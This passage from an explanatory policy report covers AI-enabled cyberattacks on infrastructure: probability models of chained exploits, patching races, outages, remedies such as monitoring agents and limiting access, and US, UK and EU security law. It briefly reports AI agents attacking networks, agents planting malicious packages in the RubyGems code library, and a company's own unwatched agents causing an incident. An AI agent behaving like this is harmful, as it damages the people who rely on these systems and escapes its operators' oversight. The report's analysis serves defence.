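p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

and the chance of passing all five is that number to the fifth power.

| Illustrative assumption | Chance of completing five steps |
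|---|---|
| One attempt at each step, all independent | 3% |
| One attempt each, attacker equally likely to be strong or weak | 30% |
| Unlimited retries, half of failures lead to expulsion | 13% |
| Unlimited retries, one failure in five leads to expulsion | 40% |
| Unlimited retries, nobody watching | Nearly 100% |

In the last three rows, the attacker's skill is the same and only the defenders' alertness changes. This is a good reason not to apply results from unwatched test networks directly to a telecoms company. It also supports CSIS's point that defenders can catch an attacker at any step of an exploit that chains several weaknesses, as many of Claude Mythos's most damaging exploits did.

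People who expect disaster make a different mistake, which is to count targets. Suppose an agent attacks 1,000 independent targets and has a 0.1 percent chance against each. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.632

or 63 percent. So even a weak attacker will probably get in somewhere. But the average number of breaches is only one, and the chance of five or more is below 0.4 percent. The chance of breaching all 1,000 is one in a number with 3,000 zeros. "AI will break into some provider this year" and "AI will break into every provider this year" sound related, and the first is almost no evidence for the second.

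Now suppose the 1,000 targets all use the same product and can be breached only if the agent finds a flaw that opens every copy, which has a 0.1 percent chance of happening. Each target faces the same risk as before, and the average number of breaches is still one. But sharing a product has lowered the chance of any breach from 63 percent to 0.1 percent, and raised the chance that all 1,000 targets are breached at once from practically zero to 0.1 percent.

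Real targets fall somewhere between these extremes. The French refrigeration attacks reached about 700 shops because so many used the same few controllers. Accidents can also spread through a shared product. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers before the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. Many needed a person at the keyboard to repair them. Even so, Microsoft estimated that the update affected less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

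Agents have already interfered with at least one shared supplier. Franzen relays a Reuters report that in May 2026 OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a public library of code that programmers build into their own software. Researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages. In assessing the risk of a very large attack, suppliers like this deserve more attention than the number of separate break-ins.

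### The race between finding flaws and fixing them

The danger depends largely on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers use them. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December 2026, argues that progress in frontier models has changed the risk for every organisation. Mikko Karikytö of Ericsson told Sabin that most security practices are based on the assumption that humans can find flaws only at a limited speed, and that this assumption no longer holds.

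A short formula gives the size of the problem:

open flaws = new flaws per week × average weeks to fix one

A company that learns of 10 urgent flaws a week and takes two weeks to fix each has 20 open at any time. If AI triples the discoveries to 30 a week and the company still takes two weeks over each, it will have 60 open. To stay at 20, it would have to fix each one in under five days.

Companies must install a fix quickly once it is published, because attackers can work out the flaw from the fix, as the automated system that Google described did. CSIS reports that attackers now start scanning for a newly announced flaw within minutes, often before security teams have finished reading the notice. Old flaws are also becoming more dangerous. T-Mobile's researchers are finding ways to exploit weaknesses that used to be impractical to attack, according to Sabin, so companies can no longer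 safely put off fixing them.

Defenders have the same tools, and sometimes get them first. CSIS describes how Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, to a selected group of companies, giving them a head start on repairs. In the long run AI might well favour defence, since developers can search new software for flaws before attackers have access to it. The transition is harder because, although large online services can install a fix in hours, a factory may have to wait for scheduled maintenance and a cheap camera may never get one.

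Making fixes faster also causes more outages. If one change in 1,000 causes an outage, a company that makes 10 changes a week will cause about one outage every two years. At 30 changes a week, it will cause about three every two years, even if haste doesn't make the staff more careless.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, large failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the network whose collapse grounded American flights. Many people suspected AI or a coordinated attack. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, but the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

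That official finding covers only one of the five failures. The FAA's, for instance, began with a misconfigured router, so it would be wrong to blame the whole week on patching. It would also be wrong to treat the week's failures as an early version of Amodei's swarm.

Five big failures can happen in the same week by chance. If failures of that size happen independently and average one a week, five or more will fall in the same week about once in five years. If they average two a week, that will happen two or three times a year. How surprising the cluster was therefore depends on how many ordinary outages one counts as large. A week like that would also give an attacker useful cover, because engineers who have just broken something themselves may take longer to suspect an intruder.

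### Four remedies

**Basic security**, meaning strong logins, separate networks, limited access rights and tested backups, has the best evidence behind it. Decent passwords were enough to stop the intruder in Monterrey, and established defences have so far held at AT&T and Comcast. These measures work against both people and agents, whichever model the agent uses. CSIS recommends building each layer on the assumption that the previous one will fail, and warns policymakers against designing rules around speculative worst cases. It published that advice in the spring, before agents had run some of the attacks it considered speculative, so its recommendation on layers now looks sounder than its warning about worst cases.

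The difficulty is that a small water utility pays the whole cost of replacing its controllers, while its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack.

**Limits on access** restrict the strongest models to approved users. They allow time for repairs, as with Mythos, but stop being useful once open-weight models catch up. They can also leave defenders without help, as happened to Hugging Face. A company that restricts a model has to decide who counts as a defender, and a town's only IT technician may struggle to prove that they are one.

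**Monitoring by AI companies** catches people who misuse the models anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared information with the authorities where it thought this appropriate. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none involved its Fable or Mythos models. That is mildly encouraging about those models' safeguards, but the report covers only selected cases that Anthropic detected. Monitoring also can't cover attackers who switch to open models. Sabin reports that several did so after Claude refused them, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence.

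Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, argues that AI companies should also watch and restrict their own agents. He told Johnson that they can limit an agent's permissions and look for unusual behaviour, though this makes agents somewhat slower and less capable. This remedy fits the Hugging Face incident best, because the agents belonged to the company that should have been watching them.

Amodei wrote the essay to propose slower AI development. He set out three steps: outside evaluators inside each leading company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, he turned this proposal into principles for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may be used to build stronger AI. He still rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian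 states must not build powerful AI first and doesn't want to lose the benefits.

Some critics think this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so wants an immediate pause in AI research and a serious attempt at an international deal. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a pause a blunder and is more sympathetic to pacing, but complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to enforce it.

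Others distrust the source. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). A commercial interest makes Martin's request for the missing steps more reasonable, though it doesn't make the botnet forecast wrong.

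A slowdown would help protect these systems mainly by giving their owners more time to repair them before stronger models arrive. It wouldn't remove the models that attackers already have, and many of the 2026 campaigns used DeepSeek or other models that an American law wouldn't cover. It would also help only if owners used the time, and American water utilities had years of warning before the attacks of summer 2026.

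### What the law requires of providers and infrastructure

The United States relies heavily on voluntary measures for telecoms security. In January 2025, after Salt Typhoon, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law obliged carriers to secure their networks, and proposed that they certify a security plan every year. Trade groups for the phone and cable companies asked the FCC to reverse the ruling. Under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, it reversed the ruling in November 2025 by two votes to one. Carr called the ruling unlawful and ineffective, and said carriers had agreed to strengthen their defences without it. Anna Gomez, who voted against the reversal, objected that it left no enforceable standard.

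Carr's position had some merit, because a general duty to be secure gives engineers little guidance and can turn into paperwork. But carriers could improve their defences voluntarily throughout the years when Salt Typhoon was inside their networks.

American rules for other infrastructure vary by industry. Since 2022 the Transportation Security Administration has required certain freight and passenger railways to separate their control systems from their office networks, so that trains can keep running if hackers break into the office network. Water utilities still have no comparable federal rule. When the Environmental Protection Agency tried to impose one, states challenged it in court, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers, and utilities argued that small systems couldn't afford to comply. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within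 72 hours, but the requirement won't take effect until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues detailed rules. In 2025 CISA postponed those rules to 2026, after companies complained that the draft covered too many firms and duplicated other reports.

Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act of 2021 requires providers to identify and reduce security risks, and lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine them up to a tenth of their turnover. A code for large and medium providers covers staff access to management systems, which the Viasat attackers exploited. Providers objected to the cost and the timetable, and the government gave the largest ones an extra year for the first measures. The last deadlines run to 2028. A bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would extend security duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT, which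 matters for attacks that come through a supplier, as at the French blood service.

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers the widest range of these systems. It applies to telecoms, energy, water, railways, aviation and the road authorities that control traffic. Important operators have to manage their risks, including those from suppliers, and send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The most important ones face fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country had to write the directive into its own law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission warned 19 of the 27 members that they hadn't finished.

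Businesses complain that they have to report one incident to several authorities under different EU laws, just when their staff are busiest. The Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing a single reporting point. In January 2026 it also proposed making mobile operators remove equipment from suppliers it considers high-risk. Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer most likely to lose business, objected that the plan judges companies by country of origin rather than technical evidence. Replacing that equipment would address fears about the supplier but do little against an AI agent with a stolen administrator's password, because that kind of attack works on any maker's router.

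The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. California has required large AI developers to publish their safety plans since January. Such laws can make it harder for attackers to get help from commercial models, but protection against those who run open models still depends on the owners of the networks and controllers.
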